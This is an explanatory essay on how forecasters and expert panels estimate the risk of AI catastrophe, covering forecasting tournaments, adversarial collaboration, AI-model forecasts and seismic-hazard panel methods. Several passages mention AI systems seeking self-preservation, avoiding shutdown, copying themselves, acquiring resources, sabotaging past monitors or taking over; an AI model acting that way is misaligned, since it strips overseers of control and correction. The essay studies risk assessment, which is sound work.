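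Researchers can instead look for near-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 such questions about AI risk. Suppose someone puts the risk at 2%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2028, and would raise her estimate to 6% if it did and lower it to 1% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 2%, as they should (0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1%). The question is informative because her estimate would either triple or halve. If she would say 2% whatever happened, the question would be useless as a test of her view, however easy it was to score. People may, however, misjudge how they would react to the answer.

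### Extending a trend from small losses to extinction

Harford suggests that smaller losses "might well tell us something about larger risks". The most direct way to use them is to fit a curve to them and extend it to larger losses. The result is fragile even with data on thousands of attacks, as titotal's terrorism example shows.

The death tolls follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. As titotal points out, the data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and extending the line to the whole human race would add another seven. The researchers also found that the exponent, which sets the line's slope, varied between 1.5 and 3 over the 50 years of data.

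That variation has an enormous effect once the line is extended. Raising the exponent by 1.5 makes events rarer by a further factor of 10^1.5, or about 32, at each tenfold step. Over seven steps, the two slopes produce answers 10.5 orders of magnitude apart, a gap almost as wide as the superforecasters' whole range for AI extinction. This calculation also depends on the line staying straight far beyond the data.

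AI is a worse case because, as titotal notes, it has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. A fitted curve would probably give an extremely low chance of extinction, and that estimate would apply only to current systems. Extinction may also have different causes from smaller disasters. LEAP's respondents most often expected a major harm event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and the frequency of such events may be a poor guide to the risk from a system that deliberately seeks control.

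### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, so they could be scored without waiting for outcomes. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results, it noted that the participants who were best at these predictions gave lower estimates of extinction risk. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts this as a reason to favour the superforecasters' figures, since people who are good at predicting other people may also be good at predicting events.

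That may be so, but the method also rewards shared mistakes. A participant who predicted that superforecasters would give the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance would have earned a perfect score on that part of the question, even though the superforecasters' estimate was badly wrong. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which could explain the result. Someone who puts extinction at 50% will probably guess too high for both groups, and someone near 1% will be closer without knowing anything more about AI.

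In the follow-up, the institute scored people against real events instead of one another's answers, and accuracy was no longer associated with low risk estimates. The resolved questions are a small and particular set, but the results don't support the idea that the people who best predicted others' answers also judged the danger more accurately.

### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a system that has AI models estimate the probability of harms ranging from about a thousand deaths to the death of at least 10% of humanity. Economic damage can also meet the lower thresholds, with $220 billion counting the same as 100,000 deaths. The system runs every week, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation.

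AIRO reports the median answer of the four most capable eligible models, with no more than one from each model family. At launch the models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians from 10 September for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The last column is the first figure divided by the second.

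| Period | Caused by AI | From any cause | AI as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 25% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 43% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 71% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 65% |

The figure for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is three times the LEAP experts' median. The four models' answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a spread of 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is far smaller than the spread among people. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they come from two companies, were probably trained on much of the same text, and can find published human estimates when they search the web.

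AIRO's advantage is that the same forecasters answer questions about small and large losses, and the questions about small losses will produce a track record within a few years. There is some reason to take the models seriously, since an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's ForecastBench test in July 2026, and the institute describes the most capable models as approaching that level. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that the systems that equal the best humans are usually specialised forecasting AIs, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. Alexander argues that the task now is to learn how that skill declines on less ordinary questions, such as what would happen if some condition held. AIRO also asks conditional questions. When each model assumed faster growth in AI capabilities over the next six months, at the 75th percentile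 of its own forecast, its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

Early results will be weak evidence about the largest losses, though. The models forecast a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe over the first year, but their forecast of 0.47% by the end of 2030 implies an average of about 0.14% a year after that, some 14 times as high. Nearly all the risk they forecast therefore comes after the first year, the earliest period for which anyone can check their smaller predictions. AIRO will also replace the models as companies release better ones, so by the time a track record is long enough to be useful, it will mostly belong to models no longer in the line-up.

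## Having the experts argue with each other

When track records can't show whose estimates to trust, the people who made them can still try to persuade one another, and researchers have arranged this several times. People new to the subject changed their answers most readily, while people who already had firm views about AI risk mostly kept them.

### Four months of argument in the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT so that participants would try to persuade each other. They forecast first alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasons. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants earned the rewards for persuasion by writing reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. After four months, the two groups' medians for extinction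 by 2100 still differed by a factor of eight.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later collected several explanations from critics in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another saw team discussions taper off over the months. If these critics were right, better-informed people with more time to talk to each other should have moved closer to agreement.

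### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023.

The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT and had given good reasons. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organisers expected them to put the chance above 10% and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

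Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read essays that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of them questioned outside experts in three seminars. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The question was whether AI would, by 2100, cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

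| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. But the higher median was still about 170 times the lower one, down from 250 times, so the gap in orders of magnitude fell only from 2.4 to 2.2.

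The debates may explain little of even that change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited the political response to AI, which had picked up after the release of GPT-4 that March. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The study had no comparison group that skipped the debates, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have changed without them.

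Opponents in other sciences don't often convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave an answer the researchers classed as complicated.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, starting with poor engagement. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups traced the sceptics' low estimates to the many steps that extinction would require, the difficulty of killing everyone, and the lack of real-world evidence. They traced the high estimates to fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, the pressure on companies to hurry, and instrumental convergence, which is the tendency of systems with very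 different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources and protection from being switched off.

The lists differed in that the sceptics were much more likely to name precaution as one of the best arguments for concern. This is the argument that a disaster this bad deserves attention even if it is unlikely. Someone can fully accept it as a reason to act without raising their estimate of the probability.

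Rosenberg and colleagues call all this "moderate evidence" against poor engagement in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because only 22 people took part, some of them still thought the other side misunderstood them, and a person can repeat an argument accurately without taking it seriously. But it is hard to argue that the sceptics' estimates were low because nobody had explained the danger to them.

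### Whether events by 2030 would settle it

Perhaps the two sides disagreed because they expected different things from AI in the next few years, in which case events would bring their views closer together. To find out, the participants and organisers collected about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four questions.

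Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by its value of information, which measures how much of a person's uncertainty the answer should remove. Their figures match a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy, with logarithms to base ten:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is zero when p is 0% or 100% and largest when p is 50%. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event happening by 2030 at 20%. If the event happens, they will lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%.

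- Their uncertainty now is H(25%) = 0.244.
- If the event happens, it will be H(6.2%) = 0.101.
- If it doesn't, it will be H(29.7%) = 0.264.
- The expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264 = 0.231.

The question removes 0.013 of the original 0.244, or about 5%. Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.244. The best question on the list removed about 5% for the median concerned participant and about 10% for the median sceptic.

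For each group as a whole, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three from a list of five alignment researchers, which included Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would halve their estimates by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' top question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%.

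The answers to some much-discussed questions, such as whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year or whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release, would not change the estimate of the median member of either group. Learning that AI had solved new mathematical problems would have only a small effect. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 20% instead of 24%, and the median sceptic at 0.12% instead of 0.10%. AI has since solved famous open problems, and based on these figures, that should have barely narrowed the disagreement.

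A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people's forecasts should be once they know the answer to a question. The crux that scored highest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table shows a typical pair's forecasts, under the aliases the study gave them.

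| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. So on average, the best crux in the study would narrow a gap of nearly 23 points by roughly one point, or about 5%. The gap would narrow only if the testers didn't find the abilities and Yael became less worried. If the testers did find them, Blake and Yael would end up further apart.

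Other cruxes should widen the gap. Riley, a concerned participant, started with an estimate of 30%, which would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their own estimates and rise to 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at one in a billion either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so the two should expect to disagree more in 2030 than in 2023.

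Logic partly explains why the expected changes are small. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%, because their possible future estimates must average 0.1%. The participants also didn't say how they would react if several of these events happened together, which might change their estimates much more.

The conditional forecasts may be unreliable. One question described two AI disasters by 2030, with a growing number of deaths. The median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters at 37% when given ten minutes to answer and 17% when given an hour. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because of political attention to AI.

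### Looking for better questions

The participants may have missed the best cruxes. McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions from their expert interviews with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Eight superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each question would change their own view of the chance of extinction by 2100.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones from the websites. The best question overall asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites. Interviews therefore seem to be a good way to find questions, although there were only eight raters and the process is laborious. Even the best question would leave almost 94% of the uncertainty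 in place, and nobody will know its answer for decades.

The most popular questions on forecasting websites are often interesting, but a person could follow the answers for years and learn almost nothing about whether to worry about extinction.

### Near agreement over a thousand years

The two sides in the adversarial collaboration were closer on the distant future. Both expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

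Sceptics gave several reasons for the 400-year delay. Some important tasks might continue to need people, as driving had, and robots might lag behind software. Society might also decide against using powerful AI, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 without it coming into wide use, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

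A participant suggested a survey on a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI. It covered extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up exactly. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concluded from these figures that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

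Most of the convergence comes from the broader definition. The medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. For the broader set of outcomes, the factor was 4.6 by the same date and 1.3 over a thousand years. Broadening the definition therefore removed about 1.6 of the original 2.2 orders of magnitude of difference, and extending the time period removed another 0.5.

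The similar totals, 30% and 40%, also hide disagreement about which outcomes are likely. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction before 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. The sceptics were more worried about people misusing AI in ways that make life much worse, giving this a 4% chance against the concerned group's 2%.

### Different starting points

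The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely happen as predicted. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought humans would survive only if many things went right. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would keep living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

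Participants could draw opposite conclusions even from facts they agreed on. They considered a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. Ten thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near.

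This explanation fits the results well but is the least tested of the four. It rests on what participants wrote and said, and the researchers didn't measure anyone's general outlook separately from their views on AI. The groups also differed in profession, social circle and how the organisers found them, and any of these could explain the difference in outlook.

### Familiarity with the arguments

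Eleven sceptics who volunteered for weeks of debate may not resemble the typical sceptical researcher. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Their answers formed two clusters:

- People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks.
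- People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. 63% had never heard the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the vocabulary were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

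Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that supported the study, and including them would raise both familiarity and concern in the sample. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied.

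Field also randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, including one that never mentioned existential risk, and found no clear difference in how their views changed. A few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had 80 hours, could explain instrumental convergence, and still finished with an estimate of 0.12%. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers ignore the question, but it can't be the main reason informed people disagree.

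A live event had more effect. At the Harvard talk in March 2026, Kestin and Soares compared the answers the same 89 people gave before and after about an hour of presentation, conversation and questions. The mean estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity beforehand | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
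| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Only two experts changed theirs, and both lowered them. The audience also grew more confident after hearing Soares make his case. Kestin and Soares warn that people may have felt pressure to answer in line with the talk. A persuasive sceptic might have moved the same newcomers the other way, so the shift is evidence about how easily people's estimates change, but only weak evidence about the risk itself. Familiarity went with concern in Field's survey but not in this audience before the talk, perhaps because the event mostly attracted people who were already worried.

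### How a group can agree for bad reasons

If discussion does bring estimates together, people may be deferring to someone prominent rather than responding to the arguments. The groups' top cruxes show how much weight they give to their peers, and Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is sensible, since people you trust have probably learned something if they change their minds. But if ten researchers adopt an eleventh's estimate, a survey will include eleven opinions based on one person's evidence.

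A number spoken aloud can also become an anchor. Suppose three people privately put the risk at 0.01%, 1% and 30%, a range of 3.5 orders of magnitude. Someone opens the meeting by mentioning 5%, and the three then answer 2%, 5% and 10%. The range has shrunk to 0.7 orders of magnitude without anyone offering an argument.

Selection can produce agreement before any discussion starts. If 10% of AI researchers think the risk is high, and they are nine times as likely as their colleagues to move into AI safety, then half of all safety researchers will think the risk is high, even if none of them has learned anything in the new field. The reverse happens at a company that worried people refuse to join. Superforecasters were also selected, because they earned the title on short-run questions, where expecting little change is often correct. Consensus within any of these groups is therefore weaker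 evidence than the group's size suggests.

### Testing whether the argument did anything

An organiser can check for these effects by collecting private answers before and after the discussion. Before seeing anyone else's number, each person should write down a probability, the two or three reasons that matter most to it, and, for each reason, the probability they would give if it turned out to be false. After the discussion, they should answer the same questions again and explain any changes.

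| Probability | Reasons | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | An argument or new information persuaded them |
| Changed | Same | Deference, anchoring or social pressure |
| Same | Changed | They learned something, but the effects cancelled out or they are defending their number |
| Same | Same | The discussion had no effect |

People don't always know why they changed their minds, so the organiser needs further checks. A random half of the participants could read the same material without joining the discussion, which would separate the effect of debate from the effects of reading and of the news. Asking everyone again three months later would show whether the changes lasted. Recording what each person predicts the others will say also helps, because people who think they are alone in their view are more likely to keep quiet about it.

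## Running a formal expert panel

Debate alone did little to bring the two sides on AI risk together. A panel can still be useful when nobody changes their mind, provided its organisers establish what each expert believes, why, and how widely each view is held. Engineers developed detailed rules for doing this after two studies in the 1980s gave very different estimates of the earthquake hazard at the same American nuclear plants.

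### Two studies of the same reactors

In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, that an earthquake like the 1886 one in Charleston, South Carolina, might strike elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. The NRC had Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimate the hazard at all 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The plants' owners paid for a separate study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which covered 56 of the sites.

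Livermore questioned 11 experts on how often earthquakes of each size occur and five on how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance. EPRI asked six teams of geoscientists about earthquake rates, and its own analysts chose three models of ground shaking.

The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's hazard estimates were consistently higher. A National Research Council panel later said the mean estimates differed by orders of magnitude.

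The medians were much closer. The Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) compares them for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, with and without one of Livermore's five ground-shaking experts, identified only as expert 5. In the table below, the ratio of medians is the department's figure for a typical site. The next column, also from the department, is a measure of uncertainty: the 85th percentile of each study's estimates divided by the median. The last two columns are calculated from these figures, assuming the estimates are lognormal.

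| Study | Median, relative to EPRI's | 85th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Mean, relative to EPRI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Livermore without expert 5 | 1.06 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 3 |
| Livermore with expert 5 | 1.67 | 11.2 | 15 | 12 |

The last column is a rough guide, because the Department of Energy found that Livermore's results were close to lognormal but EPRI's were skewed towards low hazards. On these figures, one person accounts for about half of the gap between the means, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the rest arises because the largest numbers dominate a mean, so Livermore's wide uncertainty pulled its mean far above its median. If four experts put a yearly probability at one in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at one in 100, their mean is about one in 500.

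The Department of Energy recommended using the medians and leaving out expert 5. This gave stable figures, but it meant discarding an expert's judgement after seeing how it affected the result.

### Asking the same experts again

Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993 and found that much of their uncertainty came from how it had questioned them originally. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) describes how the questioning changed. In the original study, the experts described earthquake rates with the formula log N = a − bm, where N is the expected number of earthquakes at magnitude m, and gave separate uncertainties for a and b.

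But a and b are linked. The line has to fit the many small earthquakes on record, so a steeper slope must come with a higher starting point. Suppose the records fix the rate at magnitude 4, and b could be 0.1 higher or lower than the best estimate. The rate at magnitude 7 could then be about double or half the best estimate (10^(0.1 × 3) ≈ 2), and a could be 0.4 higher or lower. A computer that varies a and b separately will sometimes combine the highest a with the lowest b, and get a rate at magnitude 7 that is about 12.6 times the best estimate (10^(0.4 + 0.7)).

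In the new interviews, Livermore asked for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes, with upper and lower bounds, and showed the experts the historical record. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainties shrank. The smaller uncertainties, together with new estimates of ground shaking, cut the mean hazard by a factor of five to 30. According to the National Research Council, the gap between the two studies fell to "small factors", but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still found Livermore's results systematically higher for hazards between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

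Better questioning would probably improve estimates of AI risk less than it improved the earthquake estimates. The earthquake experts' central estimates were close from the start, and the procedure mainly corrected the tails. People's central estimates of the risk of AI extinction differ by orders of magnitude.

### The SSHAC rules

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to write guidelines. Its seven members concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) that differences between such studies usually came from procedure, not earth science. They wanted a study to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of views in the informed technical community. "Informed" views here are those that specialists would hold if they all had the panel's data and had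 taken part in its discussions.

The guidelines separate several roles that earlier studies had mixed up:

- A proponent argues for one hypothesis.
- A resource expert supplies data or knowledge of a particular site or method.
- An evaluator weighs all the hypotheses, including ones they reject.
- An integrator combines the evaluations into one probability distribution and takes responsibility for it.

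One person can play different roles at different stages, as long as everyone knows which role they are playing. Many of the people best known for their p(doom) would make good proponents, but some might struggle as evaluators.

The guidelines also match the effort to the importance and difficulty of the question.

| Level | What happens | Who evaluates the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The integrator reads the literature | The integrator |
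| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts | The integrator |
| 3 | The integrator brings them together to debate | The integrator |
| 4 | A facilitator leads a panel through workshops and interviews | Every member of the panel |

Outside reviewers check the work at every level. Budnitz and colleagues prefer reviewers who follow the study from the start, because a flaw in the procedure is hard to fix at the end.

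They ask only whether the experts can agree that a particular distribution fairly represents the whole community, which is much easier than agreeing about the science. In the committee's own workshops, specialists disagreed about which model of ground shaking they would use if they could use only one. When they spread weights over all the models, their weights were very similar.

At Level 4, each evaluator therefore gives two sets of answers, their own and those the informed community would give. XPT participants also predicted other people's answers, but they predicted what others would actually say, whereas SSHAC evaluators judge what others would say if they were well informed.

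The second set of answers helps with outliers. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale could occur throughout the northwestern United States. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give that opinion 20% of the total weight. If the expert concedes that only one specialist in a hundred would agree, Budnitz and colleagues would give it 1%. This is fairer than deleting the opinion, but it weights views by how common they are, and a rare view can be right.

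Following the rules doesn't guarantee a narrow range of estimates either. PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of Swiss nuclear plants completed in 2004, produced hazard estimates so high and uncertain that the plants' operators paid for years of further work.

### Expert panels in NUREG-1150

The NRC had also used panels in NUREG-1150 (1990), which succeeded Rasmussen's study and reassessed the risk of severe accidents at five American plants. Reactor engineers had little data on what happens after a core melts, so the NRC asked specialists for their judgment. After critics objected to the informal methods used for a 1987 draft, the NRC repeated the work with more outside experts and trained the panels in probability.

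In the early work, experts estimated how much internal pressure would burst the containment building at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania by spreading their probability over five pressures. According to Budnitz and colleagues, the experts then found that each had "a somewhat different interpretation" of the question. A 20% weight on one pressure could mean a 20% chance that this was the building's true breaking point, or that such a building would burst at that pressure in 20% of accidents.

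A question about AI can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that a training method produces a dangerous system, and companies use the method to build 100 systems. If the expert means that each system has an independent 10% chance of being dangerous, the chance that all 100 are safe is about one in 38,000. If they mean a 10% chance that the method has a flaw that makes every system dangerous, the chance that all are safe is 90%.

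NUREG-1150 gave every expert's distribution equal weight. Budnitz and colleagues object that a fixed rule like this ignores the experts' reasons. When two experts differ only because one accepts evidence that the other rejects, an integrator can examine that evidence.

### Seven steps for a panel on AI

The SSHAC guidelines take their seven steps from the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who drew on NUREG-1150. For AI catastrophe, they might look like this:

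1. Choose questions whose answers would change the total, and write down exactly what would count as each outcome.
2. Ask for nominations from several fields, and publish the criteria for choosing panellists and for removing them. A seismic study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, could remove anyone who became the advocate of a single theory or kept arriving unprepared.
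3. Hold a meeting to explain the questions and share the same evidence with everyone. Let proponents present their cases, and have panellists restate arguments they reject until the proponents accept the summary.
4. Train the panel in probability, with practice questions that reveal overconfidence.
5. Interview each person privately. Record their best estimate, their range and their reasons, and then what they think the informed community would say.
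6. Show everyone the results and what their own answers imply. Someone who has answered only about separate steps should see the total. Then discuss the differences and let people revise their answers in private.
7. Publish the individual answers, the reasons and the rule for combining them, along with the reviewers' opinion of the process.

A Level 4 study takes a lot of time from busy people, so an organiser with a small budget would do better to run a careful Level 2 or 3 study.

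### Cooke's test questions

The steps above don't reveal which panellists are good at estimating. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed what is usually called the classical model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions.

The analyst knows the answers to the test questions and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5% point, a median and a 95% point, which divide the possible answers into four regions. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in those regions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these shares pᵢ and the observed shares sᵢ. The distance between them is:

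I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

With N questions, the analyst compares 2N × I with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so 1 is the best score and 0 the worst.

A separate information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are. It is 0 if the expert spreads probability evenly over all the plausible answers, and it rises as the probability becomes more concentrated. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, but experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

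Here are three imaginary experts who answered 20 test questions. The information scores are invented.

| Expert | True answers in the four regions | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 35% |
| Ben | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 65% |
| Carl | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 3.0 | 0.0004 | 0.03% |

Ben gets more weight than Ana because his ranges are much narrower and only slightly less reliable. Carl's ranges are the narrowest, but half the answers fell outside them, so he gets almost no weight. If the three put the probability of an accident at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, weighting them this way instead of equally lowers the average from 7% to 0.7%.

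Many real experts resemble Carl. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015 and found that 227 of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05.

Critics have mainly asked whether the weights predict performance on new questions. If an analyst uses the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the result, the method is bound to look good. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed test questions one at a time and predicted each from weights based on the others. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Colson and Cooke later repeatedly split the test questions, using one part to set the weights and the other to judge them, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of their 33 studies. This is good evidence that the weights help on questions similar to the test questions. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe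 object that analysts seldom show that the test questions require the same expertise as the questions they care about.

### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity is meant to stop senior or forceful people from dominating. In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, or two orders of magnitude. Their final answers ran from 167 to 360, about a third of an order of magnitude, but nobody could check whether they were more accurate.

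Where accuracy can be checked, the evidence for Delphi is mixed. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of individual answers, two in which they were less accurate and two ties. In a 1991 review, Fred Woudenberg found no good evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods, and thought its consensus came mainly from pressure to conform. Beard and colleagues still want researchers on existential risk to use Delphi and similar methods more often. That seems reasonable, since the alternative is usually one person's guess, provided organisers also publish the first-round answers.

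Mark Burgman and colleagues in Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) to keep the benefits of discussion without seeking consensus. Participants research a question and answer privately, giving a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. They then discuss their differences and answer privately again, and the analyst averages the second answers. In tests on questions whose answers later became known, second-round answers tended to be more accurate than first-round ones.

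These tests mostly involved quantities and events that were not extremely rare, so they can't show that a second round would improve an estimate of one in a million.

### Test questions for an event without precedent

Cooke's method needs questions that resolve soon and draw on the knowledge that matters for catastrophe. Twenty of them would be enough to expose someone like Carl. For some parts of the problem, an analyst could draw these questions from experiments that a laboratory has not yet published, asking experts to estimate what share of sabotage attempts a monitor caught, how often a model tried to copy itself, or how long a team of human defenders took to notice an intrusion.

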